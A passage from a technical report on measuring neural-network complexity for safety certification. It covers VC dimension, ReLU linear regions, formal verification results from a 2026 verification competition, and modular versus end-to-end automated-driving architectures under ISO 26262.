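These figures help predict how incomplete a set of training or test data will be. They can't serve as a limit on a component, because the size of the task would be the same for a hand-written controller. The report's advice on choosing a network's structure mentions training rate, error margin and performance as criteria, but not complexity.

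### VC dimension

Learning theory has a measure that does depend on the type of model. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way by varying its weights. For example, the rule "stop the pump above *t* bar", where training sets *t*, has a VC dimension of 1. It can label any single reading "stop" or "run", but given two readings, it can never label the lower one "stop" and the higher one "run". A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights and layers.

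The VC dimension limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In one standard form, with *n* training examples and a VC dimension of *d*, the gap in error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, no more than

√((8/*n*) × (*d* ln(2e*n*/*d*) + ln(4/δ))),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. If *d* is a million and the developer has 100 million training images, the gap could be as large as 71 percentage points. That guarantee is useless, and large networks usually do far better in practice.

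An independent test set gives a much better estimate of the error rate. The calculation used earlier for learning assurance shows that about 18,400 suitable test images are enough to measure it to within one percentage point, regardless of the network's size. The VC dimension is a reason to prefer a small model when training data is scarce, but it is of little use to an assessor who has a good test set.

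### Linear regions

Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which compute max(0, *x*). A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region, the same neurons are active and the output follows one linear formula. Counting these regions is the closest equivalent to counting the paths through a program.

Depth can increase the count enormously. Take a layer with two neurons that computes

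*g*(*x*) = 2 max(0, *x*) − 4 max(0, *x* − ½).

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the two-neuron layer's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two straight pieces. Feeding that output into an identical layer gives four pieces, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten such layers have 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer with one input can produce at most 21.

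The region count shows how finely a network can divide its inputs, which a neuron count doesn't. But like branch coverage of a decision tree, it doesn't show whether the divisions are in the right place. Nobody can count the regions of a large network, and formulas give only upper limits, which may be far above the number in a trained network.

### What verification tools can handle

A more practical criterion is whether a tool can prove a property of the network. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers one. A typical property is that a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most one brightness level in each pixel.

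Most tools work out the range of values that each layer can produce. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example of how this loses precision. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2*x*₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a tool that treats the two values as unrelated calculates a range of −4 to 4. If the safety limit is 3, the tool cannot prove that the sum stays within it, even though it does.

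These losses can build up from layer to layer. To save memory, the researchers tried using the crude method for part of the calculation. The resulting limits on the output differed from the normal method's by up to about 6 for a four-layer network and almost 800 for a six-layer one.

A "complete" tool keeps splitting an undecided problem until it has an answer, for instance by treating a neuron as active in one case and inactive in another. With *k* undecided neurons, it may face 2*ᵏ* cases. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that for some families of networks, any complete tool needs time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. This claim depends on the widely held assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. According to the paper, developers can either restrict the type of model or accept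 that they cannot certify it in some conditions.

In 2020, AVSI described a method that worked only on small networks, such as the 300-neuron ones in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. That limit is long out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table shows how many questions the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, settled with a proof or a counterexample.

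| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% | 35% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% | 2% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83% |

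The number of parameters alone doesn't predict whether a proof is feasible. PyRAT did far better on the largest network, VGGNet16, than on the smallest, a controller. This is partly because some of the questions about VGGNet16 allow only one pixel to change, while those about the controller concern its stability across a region of states. The type of network also matters, because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simpler designs.

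The traffic-sign row also shows that a verifier can settle a property by disproving it. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and proved none.

A fairer test of size compares networks that differ mainly in width. The competition's organisers give results for three pairs of image classifiers, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proved that no permitted change alters the answer:

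| Images and permitted change per pixel | Undecided: normal, wide | Certified accuracy: normal, wide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | 6.6%, 14.3% | 66.0%, 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 1.3%, 1.3% | 35.5%, 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step of 255 | 2.4%, 4.0% | 27.8%, 28.4% |

Verification left about twice as many images undecided for the wider network in two of the three pairs, and width made no real difference in the third. The wider network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images in all three. On this evidence, a smaller network is often easier to verify but isn't reliably more robust, and three pairs are too few to support a general rule.

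Size has a more predictable effect on memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's network with one very wide layer needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or half as much on each of two. The weights took up only about four of the 27 gigabytes.

### A limit based on proof

A standard could require that a qualified tool be able to decide within a fixed time whether the network satisfies its safety properties. This would follow the intent of McCabe's limit, which was to keep modules testable, without assuming that any particular count is a good substitute.

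Such a limit would still depend on details unrelated to the network's behaviour. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program called Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 questions in that set, which mixes original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT settled 78%. The same network could therefore pass with one tool and fail with another, or fail one year and pass the next.

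Verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, far more than any other tool. But that set left out most of the properties with known counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a false proof. An assessor would have to examine the verification tool as carefully as they would a compiler.

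The biggest weakness of the tools is how little they prove about networks that take images as input. ACAS Xu's five inputs describe the positions and movements of aircraft, so engineers can write requirements in terms of them and prove that the network meets them over a range of situations. Requirements for a pedestrian detector are harder to write this way because its inputs are pixels. In the competition's object-detection test, α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that a small network would still find the same object after slight changes to an image, and left the other six undecided. None of those proofs shows that the network would find a different person in a different street. For a safety function, having a few inputs with clear meanings probably matters more than having a small number of weights.

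### Components and their interfaces

The rules on complexity also cover how the parts of a system fit together. A component should be small, do one job (high cohesion), depend little on others (loose coupling) and exchange only the data it needs. A driving system with separate perception, planning and control can follow these rules at least in outline:

| Component | Receives | Produces | How a tester can check it |
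|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera images | A list of objects with positions and speeds | Compare the list with labelled images |
| Planning | The list of objects and the route | A path and a speed | Supply invented lists, such as a child running into the road |
| Control | The path and speed | Steering and braking commands | Compare the car's movement with the planned path |

Salay and colleagues pointed out that ISO 26262's rules on components have nothing to apply to in an end-to-end system, which uses one network in place of separate components. The network's layers don't count as components because they only carry out whatever function training has produced.

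Without separate components, an assessor can't understand a complex system piece by piece, and tools can't prove properties of each piece and combine them. Testing can also require more cases. Suppose perception has to cope with 600 combinations of conditions, and planning with 200 traffic situations. Testing them separately takes 800 cases, but testing every combination end to end takes 120,000. Salay and colleagues cite a theoretical result that end-to-end training also sometimes needs exponentially more examples.

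Splitting the system into modules reduces testing only if the interface carries everything the planner needs, and supporters of end-to-end training argue that it often doesn't. Suppose perception reports a pedestrian only when the detection score reaches 0.5. A person half hidden behind a van scores 0.45, so perception reports an empty road and the planner keeps its speed. A single network could learn to slow down slightly in such cases. A modular system could also pass uncertain detections to the planner, but that makes the interface larger and the planner more complicated.

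Modular systems can also fail even when every component meets its own specification. If perception measures distance from the camera and planning treats that figure as the distance from the front bumper, the car may stop two metres too far forward. If an object's classification keeps changing, as it did before the Tempe accident, a planner that receives only the latest label lacks the history needed to detect that the object has been moving steadily into the car's path.

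These weaknesses are real, but engineers can look for them. A reviewer can compare two definitions of distance, and a tester can record the data that crossed the interface before a failure. If an end-to-end network makes a similar mistake, there may be no comparable record to examine. This is a good reason to keep the division in a safety function, even if an end-to-end system drives better on average.

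Dividing a system doesn't make each part simple. Baidu's Apollo has separate modules, and an audit still found significant gaps in its compliance with ISO 26262. Salay and colleagues write that a single component can be so large that it raises the same problems as an end-to-end system. ISO 26262 limits component size to prevent this, but an assessor who cannot interpret a network has trouble judging whether it is too complex or does only one job.

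A compromise is to train the network as a whole but make it output a list of the objects it detects partway through. Engineers can then test the list, but a correct list doesn't guarantee a correct decision if the later layers also receive other signals from the earlier ones, because the car may then act on something that isn't in the list.

Despite these objections, Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to end-to-end driving in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its system around the same approach. Regulators have concentrated on how the cars behave. American law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to approve the software's structure before sale. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.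 UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in Europe and elsewhere, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes with tests on tracks and public roads. It doesn't limit the size of a network or require separate components.
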